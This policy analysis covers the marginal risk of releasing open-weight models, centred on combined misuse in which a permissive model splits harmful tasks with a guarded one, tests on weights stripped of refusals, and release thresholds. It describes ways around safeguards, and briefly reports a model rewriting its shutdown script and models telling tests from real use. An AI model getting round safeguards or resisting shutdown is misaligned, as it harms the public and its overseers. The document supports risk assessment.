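The bottom row gives each model's Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way for partners to divide what they earn together. Each partner's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. The shares always sum to the total, and none depends on who came first. But the Shapley value only divides up a total. It does not measure what would have happened if either company had held back its model.

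The baseline makes even more difference for Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24.3% of cases alone and 49.7% with Opus.

| Models people already have | Best rate before | Best rate with Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 24.3 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 42.7 | 49.7 | 7.0 |

(Jones and colleagues did not test Llama and Mistral 7B together, so the second row uses the better of their separate scores.)

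The 7.0 in the last row is uncertain. It is the difference between two rates, each with a standard error of 2.9 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so the data are consistent with an addition of anywhere from zero to about 15 points.

It also assumes that the attacker uses only one pair. An attacker who could tell which programs worked might run both pairs on every task and keep the successes. If the pair with Mistral 7B succeeded wherever the pair with Llama did, the combined rate would still be 49.7%. If the two pairs succeeded on entirely different tasks, it would be 92.4%, and Mistral 7B would have added 49.7 points. The combined rate must be somewhere between these figures, but the published averages are not enough to narrow the range.

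### What this means for open and closed releases

A closed release can carry marginal risk even if its safeguards never fail. Meta published Llama 2 70B and Mistral published Mistral 7B in 2023, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024. When the models are added in that order, Llama 2 70B raises the success rate by 3.3 points, Mistral 7B by 21.0 and Opus by 25.4. Opus adds the most, even though it refused nearly all the harmful requests. An evaluator who tested Opus alone would have found a success rate of zero and could have concluded that it posed no risk on this task.

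But closed models can also replace each other. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker guarded model, reached 39.0% with Llama 2 70B and 42.0% with Mistral 7B. If people already had those three models, Opus would add only 7.7 points, with an error of about four points. So when several similar models exist, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, even though the models together make a lot of misuse possible.

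An open release can also look harmless at first and add risk later. Alone, Llama 2 7B failed in all 300 cases, whether it got the task whole or in parts. With Haiku, it succeeded in 11%. If its developer had tested it before any suitable guarded model existed, they would have measured zero marginal risk, and they could not have recalled the weights once such a model appeared.

Tse and colleagues recommend matching precautions to how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model well below the frontier would get a simpler evaluation, and one above it would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. This approach makes sense for a model used alone, but it is a poor guide to combined misuse. For example, Mistral 7B did better than the larger Mixtral when each was paired with Opus. Tse and colleagues also want developers to test again after a material change to the model's training,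 its tools or the way it is released. They don't include the arrival of a stronger model from another company, which can change the result just as much.

The same pattern appears with newer models, though the gains are often smaller. Brown and colleagues, whose biology test paired guarded models with a small Qwen model, also tried it with four larger open-weight models. They report the results in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly and what each guarded partner added, in points. (Two of the Kimi K2 figures, its score alone and the gain from GPT-5, come from subtraction.)

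| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | GPT-5 adds | With Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 37 | 81 | 47 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 26 | 83 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 10 | 88 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 85 | 12 |

GPT-5 did not measurably raise the score of Qwen3-235B, which could already answer most of the questions. It added 37 points to Llama 3.1 405B's score, partly because Llama refused many questions when asked outright. Anyone with Llama's weights could remove those refusals, which would raise the score Llama gets on its own and leave less for GPT-5 to add. Brown and colleagues compared each pair with a single model that got the whole question at once, so some of the gains may also come from dividing the task rather than from the second model.

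If people already had GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B, publishing Qwen3-235B would raise the best rate from 71% to 73%. On its own, Qwen3-235B scores 73%. Using the same data, a developer could cite the two-point increase to call the release almost harmless, and a critic could cite the 73% score to call it dangerous.

Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to repeat this with the models of 2026, but suitable models exist. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. This looks like the earlier pairing of Llama and Opus, except that the permissive model is now only a few months behind the guarded one in capability.

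### Who should act

If two models are dangerous only together, either developer could prevent the harm by not releasing its model, and each can blame the other. The Shapley value does not settle who is responsible, because the shares change when a third company releases a model. With Mistral 7B in the set, the averages over the six possible orders are 22.2 points for Mistral 7B, 19.3 for Opus and 8.2 for Llama 2 70B. Llama's share was 23.0 before, and it fell even though Llama itself had not changed.

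The case for expecting the open developer to act is that it cannot undo a release. Anthropic can restrict Opus next month if someone finds a dangerous way to combine it with another model, but Meta cannot withdraw Llama. The open developer also knows that stronger guarded models are coming, so it cannot call a later combination unforeseeable. And it has options before release that nobody has afterwards, such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But one open developer's restraint may achieve nothing if others have published similar models. For example, removing Llama 2 70B from the set of three leaves the best rate at 49.7%.

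Removing Opus from the same set cuts the best rate to 24.3%, which is a good reason to expect the closed developer to act. Its model supplied the scarce ability, it earns money from each request, and it can still monitor accounts and close them. But it cannot see what happens on the permissive model, and the requests it receives look harmless. If it refused every request that might be one half of a misuse, it would turn away many honest customers. Some of the misuse would also move to another guarded model. With Haiku available, removing Opus would cut the rate only to 42.0%.

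A third possibility is that the main defence should come from other people, who are better placed than either developer to stop the harm. In the published version of their paper, Jones and colleagues suggest that a site where programmers share code could use frontier models to find and remove deliberately flawed programs. This would work whichever models wrote the code. They also note that this approach is expensive, that many organisations would have to adopt it, and that it misses attacks that never involve uploading anything. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about sexual images, where open developers would need help from social media platforms and sites that host specially adapted models.

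The answer therefore depends on the threat. Flawed code has to get into somebody else's project before it does damage, so it can be checked first. Someone who runs a malicious script or develops a chemical weapon uses the output directly, and developers may be the only ones who can intervene before the attack. For such threats, it seems reasonable to ask the open developer to look further ahead before release, because it decides only once, and to ask the closed developer to check again whenever a significant open model appears. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. Whether a court would hold either company liable is a separate question.

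### Success rates, harm and benefits

Harm depends on v, but also on how many people try, how much damage each success does and how much of it existing defences stop, which is why the six steps start with a threat and not with a test score. Even for automated misuse, percentage points can mislead. Suppose that an attacker wants 1,000 working programs and can tell which ones work. With a model that succeeds 3.3% of the time, they need about 30,000 attempts, and with one that succeeds 42.7% of the time, about 2,300. The second model cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about thirteen, but the attack was already possible with the first. The reduction matters a great deal if each attempt costs money or risks detection, but it may matter little if attempts cost almost nothing.

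A developer who argues that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available must accept that it probably adds fewer benefits for the same reason. A hospital that can already run one good model on its own machines gains less from the next. But a near-copy from a new company can still lower prices or make users less dependent on one supplier. Combining models can help defenders too, so a fair account would measure how much a new model improves the best results of both defenders and attackers. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or count what is lost by withholding a model, so it can inform a decision about a release but is not enough to settle one.

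### Rivals as the baseline

The choice of baseline gives developers considerable freedom. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently state which one they use. A model can add a lot of risk relative to the pre-AI baseline but almost none relative to the post-AI baseline. Because the post-AI baseline keeps rising, these small additions can accumulate over many releases.

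Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at the time let it relax its own protections if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. To apply such a rule, a company has to know how capable the other model is, how well it is guarded, and how relaxing its own protections would change the overall risk. The first two are easier to establish for an open-weight rival, because anyone can test the weights. The third is hard to estimate, and Williams and colleagues cite combined misuse as one reason, since two models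 with slightly different abilities may be more harmful together than either alone.

They compare the practice with an aviation company asking a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* similarly argues that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but seldom when people's lives are at risk. It adds that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that judging each release by what it adds makes those risks seem normal. These are good objections to using marginal risk as the only test of what is acceptable, but it is still useful to measure, since a developer needs to know whether holding a model back would change anything.

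A harder problem is whether the baseline should include models that have not been released yet. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) compared altered versions of gpt-oss with open and closed models before OpenAI published the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls such comparisons a moving target, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks. In hindsight, gpt-oss arguably only brought the added risk forward by those few weeks, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in advance. If all developers assume that their rivals are about to publish, each has a reason to publish first, which makes the assumption come true. It seems safer to count only the models that people can already use, and to report any expected releases separately.

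Closed models in the baseline need similar care. In Brown and colleagues' main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 88.7% of the questions under the best direct attack. If the baseline includes that result, none of the four larger open-weight models adds any risk, because the best pair reached only 88%. But Google can improve Gemini's safeguards or retire the model, while the open weights will remain available. Including a weakly guarded closed model in the baseline can therefore hide a permanent increase in risk. A developer can avoid this by calculating the marginal risk twice, once with every model available on the day of release and once assuming the closed models' known weaknesses have been repaired.

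## Testing a model before its weights are published

To work out what a release adds, a developer needs to know how well people could misuse the model, before anyone outside the company has tried. The developer first decides which attackers to imitate, then alters the weights as those attackers would and compares the result with the models people can already use. It then tests the new model in combination with other models that people are likely to use with it, and repeats the tests when another important model appears. Published examples exist for most of these steps, but there are hardly any of testing models in combination.

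### Choosing which attackers to imitate

A test result depends on what kind of attacker the tester assumes. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave this assumption vague or unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wants developers to write the profile down before they test, as medical researchers register the plan of a trial before they collect data. This prevents developers from deciding after a bad result that the attacker was unrealistic.

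Tse and colleagues sort actors into four broad groups. Ordinary users run whatever models they find, skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, professional teams can alter it more thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have means similar to those of the company that built it. Since a team can republish a model after removing its safeguards, a novice with no budget may be using a model that experts spent a great deal of money altering. A profile should therefore cover both the person who alters the weights and the person who misuses them.

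For combined misuse, the attacker's profile also needs to state which other models they can use, how many accounts they have, and whether they know enough to combine the answers, because these details can decide the test's result.

No single attacker profile represents everyone who might misuse a model. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A test that imitated only novices could not have shown whether the model would help such programs.

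### Testing altered weights

A worst-case test measures what a model can do after a capable attacker has altered its weights. The simplest version removes the refusals and leaves everything else alone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this with five Llama 3 models and five Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They tested each model with its safeguards and again without them, and for each version they estimated

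effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in compliance between the version without safeguards and the version with them.

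The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests when their safeguards were in place, and with up to 95% when they were removed. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. A model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 if it complies 5% of the time and 0.81 if it complies 95% of the time. For a model with 55% accuracy, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.52. The two models look equally harmless with safeguards on, so a developer who tests only the guarded version learns least about the largest models.

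The measure is rough. A model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. The formula also multiplies results from two different sets of questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive retraining.

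They also found that one of their two methods for removing safeguards usually lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the other had little effect. A tester who tried only the first method could have concluded that removing a model's safeguards makes it much less capable.

Testers can remove a model's refusals to see what it can already do. A well-resourced attacker can also train the model to do the harmful task better, so a full worst-case test includes that training. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before an open release and say they give a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could get from the weights. The result is not a true upper bound, because testers find only what their own methods bring out, and someone with better methods, or a better harness a year later, may get more. Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models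 increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes any score harder to interpret.

Few developers seem to adapt their testing to open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practices developed around closed models and fail to account for the risks particular to published weights. They propose proportional evaluation, which requires tests of open-weight models to take those risks into account. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 to April 2026 against four criteria for such evaluation. One family met all four, and most met none.

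The computing power needed may be part of the reason. Casper and colleagues point out that tests on altered weights can be particularly demanding because they involve retraining the model. But Dombrowski and colleagues did most of their work on one machine with eight graphics processors, so any company that can train a large model could run a basic version of these tests.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

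OpenAI ran a much more ambitious test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The company assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then took the attacker's role, using the company's best training methods.

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a near-final version, which it expected to be about as capable as the published one. Its researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 exercises from hacking contests,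 in which players break into deliberately flawed systems.

The altered model was compared with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

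| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Errors in 52 unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

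The third test shows why the alterations matter. The released version scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On the published protocols, the altered version scored below the experts' 54%, although OpenAI had trained it specifically to find such errors.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the altered model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

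In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and browsing the web helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its score on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, neither model succeeded without hints. OpenAI estimated that with 367 attempts at each problem, the model would solve about 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker working on a private copy of a program can make that many attempts, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

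Most of the cyber failures happened because the model ran out of time, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking ability. Better harnesses could fix some of these problems without changing the weights, so the cyber result may have become outdated faster than the biology result.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but did not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights. OpenAI had not retrained the other open-weight models it used for comparison, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison therefore probably erred on the side of caution by overestimating how much gpt-oss added.

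The test was weaker on combined misuse. OpenAI cited the 2024 experiments of Jones and colleagues and used o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what people could get from o3 with its safeguards on, by tricking it or splitting up a task. It called this an upper bound, which makes sense if the second model adds only compliance with requests that o3 would refuse. But the second model may also supply knowledge that o3 lacks. If two models each answer 60% of a set of questions correctly, together they could cover anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. OpenAI listed combining gpt-oss with other models among the methods that might have raised its scores.

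Another problem with including an o3 that never refuses in the baseline is that it assumes people can already get everything harmful that o3 could produce. If they can do so only by combining o3 with a permissive model, publishing gpt-oss could give them that model. The assumption probably had little effect on this decision, because other capable open-weight models were already available. For a new model that was much better than the existing permissive ones, it could hide most of the risk.

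Transformer criticised the test for relying on OpenAI's internal framework and lacking external oversight. SecureBio took measurements and other outsiders gave feedback, but none of them set the standard or decided whether gpt-oss met it. Transformer also complained that the baseline moves. This applies to OpenAI's own models too, since GPT-5 replaced o3 as the company's strongest model two days after gpt-oss was released. OpenAI was in an unusually good position to test gpt-oss and GPT-5 together before the public had either.

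The paper recognises part of this problem, warning that small additions to risk can accumulate and recommending that absolute as well as marginal risk be considered. It also set a higher standard than OpenAI's rivals did. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba presented no comparable evaluations with the models they published soon afterwards.

### Comparing a model with those already available

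Outside comparisons can give very different impressions of how capable open-weight models are. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testing institutes released a joint assessment of its cyber abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. All the flaws are in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages.

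Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The difference was largest at the top of the scale, where the American models gained the ability to run code of their choice on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, compared with none for Kimi K3.

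The institutes also gave the models the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But even one success means the model can attack a small, weakly defended network without human help, once someone has given it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results are weaker evidence about well-protected networks.

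UK AISI and CAISI described the assessment as preliminary and ran only a selection of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They report no retraining of the model, whose weights were not yet public. The assessment therefore compares the model as it stood and is not a worst-case test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals made little difference to its scores, but specialised training might have raised them.

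A test from November 2026 seems to point the other way. A Security, an Israeli firm that sells AI-based security, compared two open-weight models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the firm generated new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have seen them in training. Each model powered the same four-agent system, worked through 100 leads and had three runs.

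| Model | Flaws found per run | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 93% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 86% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed) | 86% | $9.54 |

The other closed models did worse, and the most expensive, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $31.85 per confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3 was the only model that found every flaw at least once over its three runs.

The two tests do not contradict each other. Web applications with planted flaws are easier targets than a modern browser, and several models scored close to the maximum, so they are hard to tell apart. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw out of fourteen. A Security also gave each model a specialised attack system, which may have made up for weaknesses that would show with less support. The comparison included no Claude models.

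The firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and it built both the benchmark and the agents. It disclosed several limits. Its cost figures leave out discovery, reporting and other parts of a full scan, and they use list prices for GLM-5.3 but actual spending for the other models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went outside its assigned lead at least 4.5% of the time, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. That is a problem for a defender with permission to test only certain systems, but hardly for an attacker. The results are good evidence that cheap open-weight models can do some useful attack work, but weak evidence that they have caught up in general.

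Even the scoring rule can change which models score higher. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on several stages of writing rules that detect cyberattacks. On the first stage, the benchmark's original scoring gave the median open-weight model 0.63 and the median closed model 0.43. Under the paper's measure, the open-weight score was still 0.63, but the closed score rose to 0.70. A developer that wants to claim its model adds little should therefore choose the tests and the scoring before it sees the results, as it should with the attacker profile.

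### Testing a model with likely partners

A test of a pair of models should set up each model as an attacker would use it. The open-weight model should have its refusals removed, and the closed model should keep all the safeguards that customers meet. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes switched off the American models' service-level safeguards. That was right for measuring the models' abilities, but in a test of a pair it would hide how much help the closed model gives with its safeguards on.

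The tester also has to run each model alone on both the whole task and the divided task, as in the 2024 experiments, and allow the same number of attempts in every condition. A test in which two models work together will still miss the method of Kaunismaa and colleagues, who used the guarded model only to train the open-weight one.

Kimi K3 would have been a good candidate for testing in combination with another model before release. On average it got about halfway through the simulated attack, which left a lot that a second model could add. The closed models that could finish the attack may refuse to do so in their commercial versions, but they might still help with parts that look like ordinary programming. The published assessment does not show whether Kimi K3 would get further with one of these models than alone.

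None of the research papers on combined misuse seems to describe a developer or government institute testing pairs of models when deciding whether to release one. A company could run such tests without publishing the results, or report them only in the documents released with a model. The nearest published equivalent is OpenAI's use of o3 without refusals, which did not involve a pair of models.

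The number of possible pairs might explain this. For their flawed-code task, Jones and colleagues combined five permissive models with three guarded ones, for a total of 15 pairs. Twenty open-weight and ten closed models would make 200 pairs, and testing each on 300 cases, as in 2024, would produce 60,000 programs to check. Jones and colleagues had already found expert labels for 12,000 outputs too expensive, so checking the results could be a bigger obstacle than running the models.

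Running the tests is fairly cheap. AISI ran each model ten times on its simulated network attack. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs for each of 200 pairs would cost about $170,000 if every run cost as much as one with Opus, and less if the open-weight model did part of the work. Retraining the open-weight models could cost far more. At the budget OpenAI assumed, at least $1 million per model, retraining twenty of them would cost at least $20 million, although each retrained model could be used in all ten of its pairs.

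A developer about to publish one model needs to test only the ten of the 200 pairs that combine its model with a closed one, which would cost about $8,500 on the same assumptions. Also testing it with the 19 other open-weight models, in case their abilities complement each other, would keep the total under $25,000. These sums leave out staff time and the cost of building the simulation, and testing several ways for the models to work together would multiply them. They are still small compared with the cost of a thorough worst-case test, so the cost of running the models is a poor reason for a developer to skip testing its own pairs.

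An institute that wants to cover the whole market faces the larger bill. It could save money by testing only the strongest models, but it might miss the most dangerous pair. In 2024, for example, pairing Claude 3 Opus with Mistral 7B worked better on the flawed-code task than pairing it with the larger Mixtral. The CTI-REALM results also suggest caution, since different models scored highest at different stages. The paper proposes sending each stage to the model that does it best. However, the scores of the best open-weight and closed models never differed by more than 0.04, so some of these leads may be due to chance.

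A compromise would be to test all 200 pairs on 30 tasks each, then test the best 20 on the full 300. That takes 12,000 outputs instead of 60,000. Short tests misrank some pairs, but they are still useful. Suppose one pair really succeeds 50% of the time and another 31%, as Mistral 7B and Mixtral did with Opus. With 30 tasks each, the weaker pair would score higher less than one time in ten, and even then the stronger pair might well be among the 20 chosen for the full test.

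The highest score in such a search probably overstates that pair's true success rate. If 20 pairs all had a true success rate of 50% and each attempted 300 tasks, chance alone would put the best score at about 55%. Testers should therefore run the winning pair again on new tasks before reporting its rate. A low score can also be misleading, because the testers may have divided the work badly between the two models.

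Developers may find it harder to get access to rival models than to fund the tests. A developer that tests its model in combination with a rival's would have to send the rival's service the kinds of requests a misuser would, and could lose its account. Government institutes are better placed because closed developers already give some of them special access. They could test the combinations for an open developer and return only the success rates, which would also keep the details of any dangerous combination private.

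### Repeating the tests

A test with partners is valid only for the partners that existed at the time. If an institute has already tested 20 open-weight models with 10 closed ones, a new closed model adds 20 pairs to test and a new open-weight model adds 10. Updating the results therefore takes much less work than producing them did, if the institute keeps its altered models and its tasks.

New model names are an imperfect guide to when tests should be repeated, because a model can improve without being renamed. AISI tested a later version of Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview, which had kept the same name, and found that it completed a second simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that attack before. An institute that waited for the next product launch would have missed the change. A better harness can also increase what a model is able to do.

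Outsiders also find abilities that earlier tests did not look for. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. By then anyone could download the model. Closed developers can still learn which requests to restrict from tests repeated after publication, and other open developers can learn what to test before they publish.

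Before release, a developer can try to anticipate some of the future models that its own model could be combined with. It could ask human experts to stand in for a very capable guarded model and answer only the requests that such a model would accept. If the new model still failed at a harmful task with their help, a stronger closed model would probably not make much difference to that task. If it succeeded, the developer would know that the new model's safety depended on the limits of today's closed models. Experts are expensive and slow, so this test would suit a small number of the most serious threats. It also would not cover a future model that is better than the experts, or one that accepts requests they would have refused.

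## Setting the level of risk at which weights are withheld

Developers can't use test results to decide on a release until they have defined which results are unacceptable. They do this with thresholds, which are levels of capability, risk or training compute at which they add protection or withhold the weights. It helps to set thresholds before testing, because a company that has spent months training a model has a strong incentive to find its results acceptable.

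### Four kinds of threshold

| Threshold | How easy it is to measure | What it misses | How it treats combined misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy: the developer knows it before anyone tests the model | Better training methods, later retraining, better harnesses | Ignores it |
| Measured capability | Harder: needs good tests, ideally on altered weights | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Counts it only if the tests include partners |
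| Position relative to the frontier | Harder: needs the same tests on rival models | Whether the frontier itself is already dangerous | Treats other models only as substitutes |
| Added risk | Hardest: needs the best misuse rate with and without the new model | Small additions that build up over many releases | Counts it if the baseline is a set of models |

Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is a poor guide to misuse, though lawmakers like it because a company can work it out from its own plans. An ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ operations. Mistral 7B has about a tenth as many weights and would have needed about ten times as much text to reach the same total.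 In the 2024 experiments, Mistral 7B alone wrote working flawed code in 24% of cases, compared with 3% for Llama 2 70B, and it did at least as well as Llama 2 70B when each was paired with Claude 3 Opus. A compute threshold between the two would probably have blocked the release of Llama 2 70B, the less dangerous model.

Many large developers use capability thresholds instead of compute thresholds. A capability threshold concerns what people could do with a model, so it is closer to the harm than compute is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve company policies, including OpenAI's and Meta's. But if the developer tests only the new model, a model that can be misused only in combination with others will pass. Claude 3 Opus, for example, never produced flawed code by itself.

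A developer who sets the threshold relative to the frontier doesn't have to say how much capability is dangerous, which is useful because nobody knows exactly. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, argues for judging risk in absolute terms as well as by distance from the frontier. This seems right, because if closed models passed a dangerous level a year ago, an open-weight model six months behind them has passed it too.

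Added risk takes the most work to measure, because the testers have to search for the best combination twice. It is also hard to measure precisely. With 300 tasks in each condition and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about four percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes about 5,000 tasks in each condition, or somewhat fewer if both conditions use the same tasks. If a rule allows each release to add two points, a test of ordinary size therefore can't reliably show whether a release complies.

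### DeepSeek's three levels

In an earlier account of how it trains its models, DeepSeek wrote that it publicly released all their weights under the permissive MIT License. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failing grades for safety. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy. The company still favours open weights, but it will now decide separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights.

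The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. For each, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through a service. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the comparison gives one of three levels.

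| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented margin of safety; committee approval |

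A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and the margin is the distance between that outcome and the risk that remains after all precautions. If DeepSeek judges this risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 gives an idea of how the levels would work. Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but far below the leading American models, so on that result alone DeepSeek's rules would have put it at L2 for cyberattacks. But if another company had published a stronger open-weight model a week earlier, Kimi K3 would have been at L1 with the same capabilities, and its developer could have skipped the red-line analysis.

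L3 may seldom apply for now, because the best open-weight models are still months behind the closed ones. But DeepSeek compares models area by area, and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that a model can trail in broad evaluations and still have a worrying ability in one task. The upper reference point may also be hard to measure, because closed models may refuse the tests, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. A tester who counted refusals as failures would underestimate the frontier and so place more of DeepSeek's models in L3, though this would at least be an error on the side of caution.

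刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release in all four areas without the filters that protect its own service. An evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, shows why this is useful. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters, compared with 12% with them. However, testing without filters only simulates someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged, so an L3 model's margin of safety should also hold in a full worst-case test.

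Outsiders will struggle to judge whether the margin is large enough. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and, according to ChinaTechNews, does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin for its strongest models. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek has promised to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that release them, and to explain in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the weights.

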